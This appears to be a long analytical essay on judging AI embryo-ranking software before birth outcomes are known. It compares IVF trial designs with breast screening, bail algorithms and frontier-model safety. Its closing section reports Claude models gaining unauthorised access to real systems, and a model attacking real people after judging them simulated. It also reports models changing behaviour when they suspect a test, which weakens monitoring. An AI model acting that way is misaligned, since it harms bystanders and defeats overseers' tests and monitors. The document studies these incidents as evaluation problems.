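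Slow outcomes don't make this inevitable, since Dutch clinics wait just as long for births as British ones do. But British clinics can charge patients for an unproven extra for as long as the question stays open, while Dutch clinics can't and so lose revenue when a trial is missing. That may change, as ministers told the House of Lords in July 2026 that they were considering reforms to fertility regulation (Hansard, *IVF Treatment*, 2026).

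## Study designs that would give clearer answers

The iDAScore trial took more than four years and ended without a clear answer. About two-thirds of its patients would have received the same embryo in either group, so they added noise but no information about the software. Researchers can learn more from the same number of patients if they hide a test result until the outcome is known, or randomise only the patients whose treatment would change.

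### Hiding the result until after the transfer

The largest example of a hidden result comes from genetic testing. A mosaic embryo has some cells with a normal number of chromosomes and some with an abnormal number. Laboratories infer mosaicism when the amount of DNA from a chromosome in a few biopsied cells falls between the normal and abnormal ranges. Clinics have typically transferred mosaic embryos only when a patient had no euploid (chromosomally normal) ones, and some clinics discard them.

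Gill, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy mosaicism reporting lacks clinical predictive value*, ran a non-selection study, in which clinics transferred embryos without using the result under test. The laboratory told clinics which embryos were clearly aneuploid but not which of the rest were mosaic. Embryologists chose among the rest by usual criteria such as appearance and speed of development. The researchers looked up each embryo's mosaic status only after the transfer. The main dataset has 9,828 single-embryo transfers at US clinics between 2020 and 2022.

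| Hidden result | Transfers | Live births |
|---|---|---|
| Euploid | 8,421 | 60.0% |
| Low-level mosaic (under 50% abnormal) | 1,035 | 55.6% |
| High-level mosaic (50% or more) | 372 | 46.5% |

The two kinds of mosaic embryos combined had a live birth rate of 53.2%, 6.8 percentage points below the euploid rate (95% confidence interval about 4 to 10, calculated from the counts).

Earlier studies had found much larger gaps. Ottolini, Caroselli and Capalbo (2026), in *Reproductive outcomes of mosaic embryo transfers*, a review by three of the study's authors, describe two in which clinics knew the mosaic status. The rates of ongoing pregnancy or birth were 20 points lower for mosaic embryos in one and 15 points lower in the other. But the patients who received mosaic embryos in such studies had mostly run out of euploid ones, or never had any, so their prospects were worse to begin with. When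 nobody at the clinic knows the result, it can't affect which patients receive a mosaic embryo or which embryos get a recorded outcome. (Some of the difference between studies may also come from laboratories drawing the line in different places.)

Even with the mosaic result hidden, some embryos had no outcome. As Remembryo's *Large study questions the value of reporting mosaic PGT-A results* explains, clinics still did not transfer the clearly aneuploid embryos, so the study can't show how many of those could have become children. Embryos too poor to biopsy and spare embryos still in the freezer also have no outcome.

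Gill and colleagues conclude in the preprint *PGT-A Mosaicism Reporting Lacks Clinical Predictive Value* that mosaicism "should not guide embryo selection" in routine practice, mainly because adding it to a model of live birth raised the AUC only from 0.552 to 0.555. They repeated the analysis on 5,487 European transfers, where the corresponding AUCs were 0.569 and 0.578.

The AUC is a poor test of this claim because mosaic embryos are uncommon. Based on the US counts, mosaicism alone would have an AUC of only about 0.52, even though the difference in births is real. On these figures, a patient with one euploid and one high-level mosaic embryo would still do better to start with the euploid one. The claim that low-level mosaics do as well as euploid embryos is also weakly supported. Remembryo reports a P value of 0.0503 for that comparison, presumably after adjustment for other factors, and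 the raw gap is about 4 points.

The case for not reporting mosaicism is stronger if clinics would otherwise discard the embryos, since nearly half of even the high-level mosaics led to a birth. Ottolini and colleagues also argue that many high-level mosaics are mislabeled aneuploid embryos. In one study they cite, 55% of high-level mosaics had an error that began in the egg or sperm, compared with about 5% of low-level ones. A better test for such errors might remove most of the difference. Many of the researchers work for Juno Genetics, which ran the tests, or for the IVIRMA clinic group, though they declared no conflict of interest.

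The obvious ethical objection is that the laboratory withheld information that might have helped patients. If a euploid embryo had been available to all 372 patients who received a high-level mosaic one, using it might have led to about 50 more births. But nobody had good evidence of this beforehand. An earlier and smaller non-selection trial, *Mosaic human preimplantation embryos and their developmental potential*, had covered only low and medium levels of mosaicism and found almost equal birth rates. In 2023, ASRM's *Clinical management of mosaic results from preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy* still treated it as an open question whether reporting mosaicism helps patients or only worries them. Hiding a result is defensible while that question is open, provided that patients agree to it. Hiding a clear aneuploidy result would be much harder to justify, so the outcomes of transferring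 those embryos will probably remain unknown.

For image-based AI, a clinic could run the software on every embryo, hide the scores, and compare them with births later. This would stop the software from influencing its own test data, but the design would work less well than it did for mosaicism. Mosaicism is largely invisible under a microscope, so embryologists unknowingly transferred many mosaic embryos. But they can see many of the features that lower an embryo's iDAScore, so they would still avoid those embryos.

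### Randomising only the discordant cases

A trial can get round this by sometimes transferring the software's choice when the embryologist would have chosen differently. It would work like this:

1. The embryologist grades the patient's embryos and records a first choice.
2. The software scores the same embryos, and a computer compares the two choices.
3. If they match, the doctor transfers that embryo and the patient is not randomised.
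4. If they differ, the computer picks one of the two choices at random.

The main analysis compares pregnancies between the two randomised groups. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* (Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a general method for comparing medical tests. It suits embryo ranking unusually well because scoring an embryo doesn't interfere with grading it, and both results are ready within minutes.

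The saving is large. Suppose that embryologists achieve a 48% pregnancy rate and the software would raise it to 53%. An ordinary trial with an 80% chance of detecting this, using a two-sided 5% test, needs about 3,100 patients. If the two choices differ for 34.2% of patients, as in *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF*, a 5-point overall gain means 14.6 points in the discordant cases. The number to randomise is then

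patients per group = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.146² ≈ 184

or about 370 in total. (The 0.25s assume pregnancy rates near 50%, where chance variation is greatest.) To find them, the clinics would have to screen about 1,080 patients with at least two usable embryos. Here are the same figures for smaller effects:

| Overall difference | Difference in discordant cases | Ordinary trial | Discordant-only trial: randomised | Discordant-only trial: screened |
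|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 14.6 points | 3,100 | 370 | 1,080 |
| 3 points | 8.8 points | 8,700 | 1,020 | 3,000 |
| 2 points | 5.8 points | 19,600 | 2,300 | 6,700 |

The iDAScore trial enrolled 1,066 women, almost exactly the number in the top row, but its actual design gave it only about a 37% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. The table also shows that the method would still need thousands of patients to detect a 2-point difference.

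Fertility researchers have already used this design. *The FOAM study*, a Dutch trial protocol, compares two ways of checking whether a woman's fallopian tubes are open. The team planned to give 1,163 women both tests and randomise only those with conflicting results, expected to be about 82. When tests disagree this rarely, screening becomes the main expense. In *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate*, Elzner, Pepić and colleagues (2025) consider a hypothetical follow-up in which 8.4% of women have conflicting results. Detecting a 10-point difference among them would require testing 9,286 women to find 780 with conflicting results. An ordinary trial of the same question would need roughly 110,000 women.

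The share of discordant cases can only be estimated before a trial begins. If it were 25% instead of 34% and the effect in each discordant case stayed the same, the clinics would have to screen about 1,480 patients instead of 1,080. Elzner and colleagues recommend using the overall success rate to recalculate the sample size partway through the trial, without looking at which group is ahead. Their software can also update the discordant share, although they did not test that option.

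The design has some costs:

- **Staff may drop patients from the trial.** *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* warns that staff who know the tests conflict may be reluctant to leave the decision to chance, and that consent becomes harder. Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing diagnostic tests*, recommend randomising before testing, so that nobody can react to the results. In an IVF laboratory, the computer could make the assignment early and conceal it until the embryologist has recorded a choice.
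- **Discordant patients are unusual.** They may have more embryos, or more that look alike. The trial can still estimate the effect on all patients by multiplying the difference by the discordant share, but only if the screened patients resemble those the clinic normally treats.
- **It tests a fixed rule.** The result shows whether to follow the software or the embryologist when they disagree. It doesn't show what happens when an embryologist sees the score and decides whether to accept it, as in LOTUS. For that, researchers would have to treat the embryologist's choices before and after seeing the score as the two options.

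A cautious clinic could instead use what Hot and colleagues call random disclosure. Every patient's embryos receive both rankings, but the computer reveals only one, chosen at random. Staff don't know which patients have discordant rankings, and researchers can analyse either all patients, as in an ordinary trial, or only the discordant cases. The iDAScore trial would have followed this design if the laboratories had also run the software in the control group and hidden the results from staff.

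Some patients may object to letting chance decide whether the software overrules the embryologist. The objection is fair if there is good reason to think the embryologist's choice is better, but in that case clinics shouldn't be selling the software as a way to choose embryos. The embryo that isn't selected stays frozen, so the patient can still use it.

### What the NICS-AI trial could detect

The NICS-AI trial, which adds DNA from the culture fluid to the ranking, has a better main endpoint than most: live birth after the first transfer. The researchers will also count births from up to three transfers within a year. *Noninvasive Implantation Potential vs Morphology-Based Selection in IVF Single Blastocyst Transfer* lists safety follow-up until a year after birth. The trial will enroll 520 women who are aged 35 to 43 or have had repeated miscarriages, and each must have at least two usable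 blastocysts.

These outcomes take years to measure. Syfrah (2026), which republishes trial registrations, lists a trial with a planned start in April 2026, main results data due by April 2030 and completion due in March 2032. The entry describes the trial as multicentre but lists only one hospital, in Guangzhou.

With 260 women per group, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting an increase in live births from 25% to about 36%, or from 43% to about 55%. It will probably miss an increase of 5 percentage points. The starting rates come from the control group in an earlier study of NICS-AI by Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), where 25.0% of women aged 35 and over and 42.9% of all women had a live birth.

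A gain that large is less implausible here than it would be for software that only looks at pictures. Older women have many aneuploid blastocysts, which rarely lead to a birth, so a test that reliably ranked a euploid embryo first could make a big difference. Li and colleagues found live birth rates of 56.7% with NICS-AI and 42.9% without it, even though the women in the NICS-AI group were on average older and had more previous miscarriages, which should have lowered their birth rate. But the study was not randomised, and the NICS-AI group had only 90 women. One of its corresponding authors has an address at Yikon Genomics, a genetic-testing company.

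In the 2026 randomised trial of a similar approach, chromosome testing on culture fluid, pregnancies lasting beyond 12 weeks were only 1.9 percentage points more common with the test. If NICS-AI has an effect of that size on births, its trial has about a 7% chance of detecting it.

Even a clear success wouldn't show that the AI part works, because the control group gets no chromosome test and any gain could come from that test alone. A third group, whose embryos are ranked by the test result and a simple fixed rule, would separate the AI's effect from the test's. If 40% of women give birth after their first transfer, the trial will produce only about 100 babies per group, so its safety follow-up can detect only very common harms.

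### Following births through registers

Birth registers are large enough for researchers to detect many rare harms, but they would have to link each birth to later health records and to the clinic's record of the AI's first choice, the embryologist's first choice and the embryo transferred.

Registers are much less reliable for judging whether a method increases births. *Live birth outcomes in real-world studies*, a table of studies of chromosome testing, contains a striking example from the Latin American register. The births are the same in both rows:

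| Live births counted | Without chromosome testing | With chromosome testing |
|---|---|---|
| Per transfer | 34% | 41% |
| Per cycle or egg retrieval | 24% | 17% |

Testing looks helpful in the top row and harmful in the bottom row. The top row leaves out patients whose embryos all test as aneuploid, because they never have a transfer, while the bottom row includes them. Neither row gives the effect of testing, because the patients who choose it may differ in age and history from those who don't. Wilkinson and Stocking (2021) accept that non-randomised studies may reveal large effects, but point out that researchers usually can't tell whether a difference comes from something they failed to measure.

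Registers would be more useful as the follow-up for a randomised trial. If a computer has randomly assigned 370 discordant patients to control for confounding, researchers can use a register to track their births, later transfers and children's health over many years at little extra cost. To detect rare harms, they would still have to pool many such trials. The ethical difficulty is privacy, because parents would be agreeing to long-term use of their child's health records before the child is born.

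### Testing a new version in the background

A company can't run a five-year trial for each software update, but it can run the new version alongside the old one without showing anyone the new scores. *AI as an intervention* calls this a silent trial. In an embryology laboratory, it would quickly show how often the new version ranks a different embryo first, whether it fails on some cameras, and whether scores have shifted at particular clinics. Clinics that do genetic tests also know the sex of each biopsied embryo, so they could check, without waiting for births, whether the new version favours males more than the old one did.

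A silent trial can't show whether the new version chooses better embryos. When the two versions disagree, the doctor transfers the old version's choice, and the new version's choice may never have an outcome to compare. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review of medical AI, notes that there is no formal guidance on running silent trials and finds little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire their models.

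*Transforming sepsis management* raises the ethical concern that silent AI in hospitals may hide a warning that might have helped the patient. This concern is serious when software detects a life-threatening infection, but it matters less for a new embryo score, because nobody yet knows whether following the score would help.

### When an update needs a new trial

In the US, a company can already submit a plan for future changes together with its device (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). The plan should describe the changes, how the company will develop and validate them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The company then needs no new application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

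This system is sensible if the validation method is good. For embryo ranking, a plan that only required each new version to match the previous version's AUC on past transfers would repeat the problems of the original validation. A better plan would start by counting the patients whose first-choice embryo changes, since the update can affect only their chances.

The 24-point gap in Kato's study of KIDScore is a reasonable upper estimate of the difference between two embryos that both look usable. If an update changes the first choice for 2% of patients, the pregnancy rate is unlikely to move by more than about half a point, and a silent trial should be enough. If it changes the first choice for 20%, the rate could fall by almost 5 points, which is about the whole margin that the iDAScore trial allowed.

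In the second case, the company could randomise only the patients for whom the old and new versions disagree. If they disagreed for 20% of patients and the new choices were 15 points better or worse, the trial would need to screen about 1,750 patients to randomise about 350. The mosaicism study averaged about 300 transfers a month. At that rate, screening would take a large clinic group about a year and a half, even if only a third of patients were eligible and agreed to take part.

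Each updated model should be compared with the last version tested in a trial, not with the previous update. Ten updates that each change which embryo is chosen for 3% of patients could together change it for almost 30%, although none would look important alone. Small losses can also add up across noninferiority trials. If each new version is allowed to be 2 points worse than the one before, five successive versions could lose 10 points without any of them failing its trial.

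Some changes need a new trial no matter how little the rankings differ. If a clinic starts discarding low-scoring embryos, the first embryo chosen for transfer stays the same, but patients can lose embryos they would have used later. Moving from blastocysts to day-3 embryos also changes the task, so the earlier result no longer applies. *Evaluating the efficacy, safety, and clinical effectiveness of IVF (2026)* suggests platform trials among other designs for IVF. In a platform trial, researchers add or drop treatments while the trial keeps running. A clinic group could test successive software versions this way, with embryologists' choices as a permanent comparison, without setting up a new trial each time.

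## Other AI systems judged before their outcomes are known

Developers, doctors and courts have also had to judge other AI systems before the outcomes were known. In breast screening, the outcomes are slow to appear. In bail decisions, nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. With the most advanced AI models, the outcome that matters most is a catastrophe that has never happened.

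| Use of AI | Outcome to check | Wait | Cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo ranking | Live birth | About 9 months after transfer | Transferred embryos |
| Breast screening | Cancer that screening missed | 2 years | Nearly every woman screened |
| Bail prediction | Missed court date or new arrest | Until trial | Released defendants |
| Frontier-model safety | Catastrophic misbehaviour | Unknown | None so far |

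### Breast screening: a two-year wait

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for mammograms, and two radiologists normally read each woman's images. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which examinations need two readers. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). In the AI group, software called Transpara marked suspicious spots and scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

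The slow outcome was *interval cancer*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines this as a breast cancer that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than the ones screening finds.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
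|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 (82 cases) | 1.76 (93 cases) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rise in sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, was statistically significant (P = 0.031). According to Lund University's release *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, and the AI group had 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes.

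The fall in interval cancers met the trial's noninferiority test, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* points out that it was not statistically significant. A simple calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval from 34% fewer interval cancers to 19% more. MASAI is therefore good evidence that the AI doesn't miss many more dangerous cancers, but weaker evidence that it misses fewer.

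The AI group had about 74 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the group should have had about 74 fewer interval cancers, so most of them would probably have stayed hidden for at least that long. Some would have been larger by the next screening, so finding them early helped. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had unnecessary treatment. The expert panel thinks the extra detections suggest real benefit, because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but some small cancers grow very slowly, and only longer follow-up can show how many of these did.

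### Why MASAI could afford to wait

MASAI's follow-up lasted more than twice as long as a pregnancy, so the wait for outcomes alone can't explain why IVF trials have struggled. MASAI had about 100 times as many participants as the iDAScore trial. It needed that many because a trial the size of iDAScore's would have had about two interval cancers in total.

The trial could recruit so many women because they were already coming for mammograms. The AI only changed what happened to the images afterwards, and Lund University says a woman would notice no difference. The screening programme was public, and public and charitable money helped to pay for the trial. An IVF trial usually has to recruit patients one by one at clinics that treat far fewer people. But an IVF patient would not notice the main change either, since she has the same transfer whichever method picked the embryo. A national IVF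 programme could randomise patients as part of its routine work in much the same way.

The researchers also checked some results before two years had passed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a planned safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. Screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Although these early results were a proxy, the team used them to protect participants while waiting for the better outcome measure. A sharp drop in detection would have given the team a reason to stop early.

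Nearly every woman also eventually had an outcome. If the software gave a low score to a woman with a growing tumour, she could still develop symptoms and get a diagnosis, whereas an embryo with a low score may stay in the freezer and have no outcome to check.

That makes it easier to evaluate updates on old images. MASAI used Transpara 1.7, and a newer version was available by the time the results came out. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on mammograms from women whose later cancers were known. The new version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were almost the same (44.5% and 45.0%). Under MASAI's rules, the update would send more of the cancers that radiologists already find to a second reader, but hardly any more of those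 they miss. Testing on old records works less well for iDAScore, because many of the embryos a new version ranks highest have no known outcome.

### Bail: outcomes that jail conceals

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial, often on condition of paying bail. Some courts use algorithms to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date or commit a crime if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to explain selective labels. A defendant in jail can't miss court or commit a crime outside, so the data can't be used to check whether the judge was right to detain them.

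One way to fill the gap is to use differences in strictness between judges. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to a lenient judge and 1,000 to a strict one.

| Who decides | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 180 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 144 |
| Lenient judge, then the algorithm jails the 100 it rates riskiest | 800 | 130 |

The last two rows have the same number of releases, but fewer of the people released miss court when the algorithm chooses the extra 100 to detain. The comparison involves no guesswork, because the lenient judge released all 900 and the court recorded what each of them did. Researchers call this method "contraction" because it shrinks the lenient judge's list of releases. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a 2017 study that used it on real bail data and found that algorithms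 could outperform some judges.

In the best-known bail study, published in 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used arrests in New York City to estimate that an algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to about a quarter without jailing more people. To get that figure, they had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, because contraction can test only decisions stricter than those of the most lenient judge. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, the records contain no outcomes for defendants of that kind.

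Later work has focused on this weakness. Judges may know things that the algorithm's data leave out, such as how the defendant behaved in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then give only a range for the algorithm's performance. To get a single figure, researchers must assume that released and jailed defendants with the same recorded facts would have behaved alike, and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release.

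Bail also depends on money. A judge may be willing to release a defendant who then stays in jail because they can't pay, so the missing outcomes partly reflect poverty. Similarly, in IVF, a second-ranked embryo gets an outcome only if the patient returns for another transfer, which they often have to pay for.

The recorded outcome can be misleading. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending, and police don't arrest everyone who commits a crime. IVF has less of this problem because a clinic that follows its patients can record a birth with very little error.

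### Could differences between embryologists fill the gap?

Contraction doesn't suit the choice of the first embryo, because every embryologist picks exactly one. Embryologists differ, as Alife's ROVER study showed, but none is more lenient than another, so none has a longer list of chosen embryos to shrink.

Researchers could instead compare pregnancy rates between embryologists who choose the software's top-ranked embryo more often and those who choose it less often. Suppose a laboratory assigns patients to embryologists by rota, and embryologist A picks the top-ranked embryo for 70% of patients and embryologist B for 60%. If the top-ranked embryo has a pregnancy rate 15 percentage points higher than the embryologist's choice when the two differ, A's patients should have a pregnancy rate 1.5 points higher than B's. Detecting a difference that small would take about 17,400 patients per embryologist.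 A trial that randomised only patients for whom the two choices differ could detect the 15-point effect with about 350 patients.

The comparison could also go wrong in ways that are less of a problem with judges. Besides choosing the embryo, an embryologist may inject the sperm, take the biopsy and thaw the embryo. If A is better at thawing, A's patients will have more pregnancies for reasons unrelated to the software. Laboratories may also give difficult cases to senior staff, or have two people choose the embryo together.

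The method fits decisions about *discarding* embryos better, because embryologists can be strict or lenient about which ones they keep. Suppose one embryologist freezes 60 of every 100 blastocysts and another freezes 50 of every 100 from similar patients. The extra 10 include borderline embryos that the stricter embryologist would have discarded. If doctors transferred them, the outcomes would show how many were viable, which iDAScore's training data can't show. But doctors would usually transfer these embryos last, and many patients would have a baby or stop treatment before then.

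Bail research offers a more practical idea for training. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes filling in missing outcomes only where experts consistently make the same decision. Vitrolife labelled every discarded embryo a failure. It could instead ask several embryologists to review the videos and keep the "failure" label only when all of them would reject the embryo. An embryo that stopped developing at eight cells would keep its label, while a slow blastocyst that the reviewers disagreed about would be left unlabelled. This would remove many of the doubtful labels, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that all embryologists share.

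In IVF research, a doctor can also pick at random between two good embryos and keep the other frozen. Courts mostly lack this option because releasing defendants at random to see who reoffends could endanger the public.

### Frontier models: a catastrophe nobody has observed

AI companies have to decide whether a new model is safe enough to use before they can know how it will behave in every situation. One worry is *misalignment*, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of this and other dangers, and raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

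Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases such a rating on several claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that known misalignment should do little harm, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the scenarios considered. The company can't support the rating by counting catastrophes, so its evidence includes experience with earlier models and tests of the new ones. Behaviour in tests is therefore a proxy for behaviour in real use, just as blastocyst formation is a proxy for birth.

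*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for the evaluation group METR. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They considered the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. A low risk rating that depends on limited capability may not hold for the next model, even if its alignment is unchanged.

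Jurkovic and colleagues also had less evidence to review than an ordinary trial report provides. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions. By contrast, the FDA's summary of LOTUS gave outside readers pregnancy counts they could recalculate.

METR had much more access for a later assessment of a different risk, that AI will speed up AI research dangerously. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is a sensible substitute for an outcome nobody can wait for, but it works only if people can agree on whether a model has crossed it.

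### How many transcripts count as evidence?

A long record without disasters is reassuring only if the model had chances to cause one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard it is to count those chances. The company found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

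Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other incident as severe.

Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of about one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Most of the added transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into a real system, so the lower rate is not good evidence of greater safety. Those transcripts resemble the discarded embryos in iDAScore's test, which raised the AUC because they were easy to classify. The most useful rate would cover only situations in which the model could have done serious harm, but nobody has a complete list of those.

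The count also depends on how reliably the scan detects incidents. The scan found all four known incidents again, which is a good sign, but a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Because Claude is reviewing Claude, the reviewer might also overlook the same things as the model under review. An IVF clinic may lose touch with a patient, but it doesn't need a second AI to determine whether a baby was born.

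### When the model recognises a test

Tests are a worse guide to how a model will behave in use if it behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test. A model can consider this without acting differently, so the important question is how often its behavior changes as a result.

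cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measure that comes closer. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. That objection is right, because a model that behaved slightly more politely in 43% of tests would be much less worrying than one that hid dangerous behaviour in 1% of them.

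A test of an AI model can understate or overstate the danger, and it isn't obvious which. The model might behave well because it suspects that it is being watched, or badly because it concludes that nobody real can get hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a case from July 2026 in which Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with its test. When the team recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

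Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since the model in the original incident wrongly believed it was in a simulation, and its targets were real. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test.

Developers also use monitors, often other AI models, to watch a model in real use and stop it before it causes harm. Monitoring depends less on tests, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

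### Where the comparison breaks

Embryos develop and implant the same way whether or not anyone is evaluating them, so researchers can remove much of the bias in embryo data by randomising patients and hiding results from staff. An AI model may behave differently if it detects a safety test, so the test has to be hidden from the model itself. This gets harder as models get better at detecting signs of a test, and adding more test cases of the same kind won't help if the model can recognise all of them.

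IVF outcomes are also common enough that a trial with a few thousand suitable patients can detect a moderate difference between two methods. No equivalent trial exists for catastrophic misbehaviour, because nobody could ethically run one with a catastrophe as the endpoint, and a noninferiority margin that allowed "a few more" catastrophes would make no sense.

A model's failures can also happen together. If software picks the wrong embryo for one patient, the next patient's result is mostly independent of that error. But copies of the same AI model share the same flaws, so a situation that triggers one flaw could affect thousands of copies at once. A million uneventful runs in ordinary conditions may therefore be little evidence of how the model will behave in unusual ones.

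AI developers do have one advantage over embryologists. They can copy a model, put it in the same situation a thousand times and change one detail, as Järviniemi and colleagues did when they recreated the July incident. An embryologist can't transfer the same embryo twice or find out what would have happened if the doctor had chosen its sibling.
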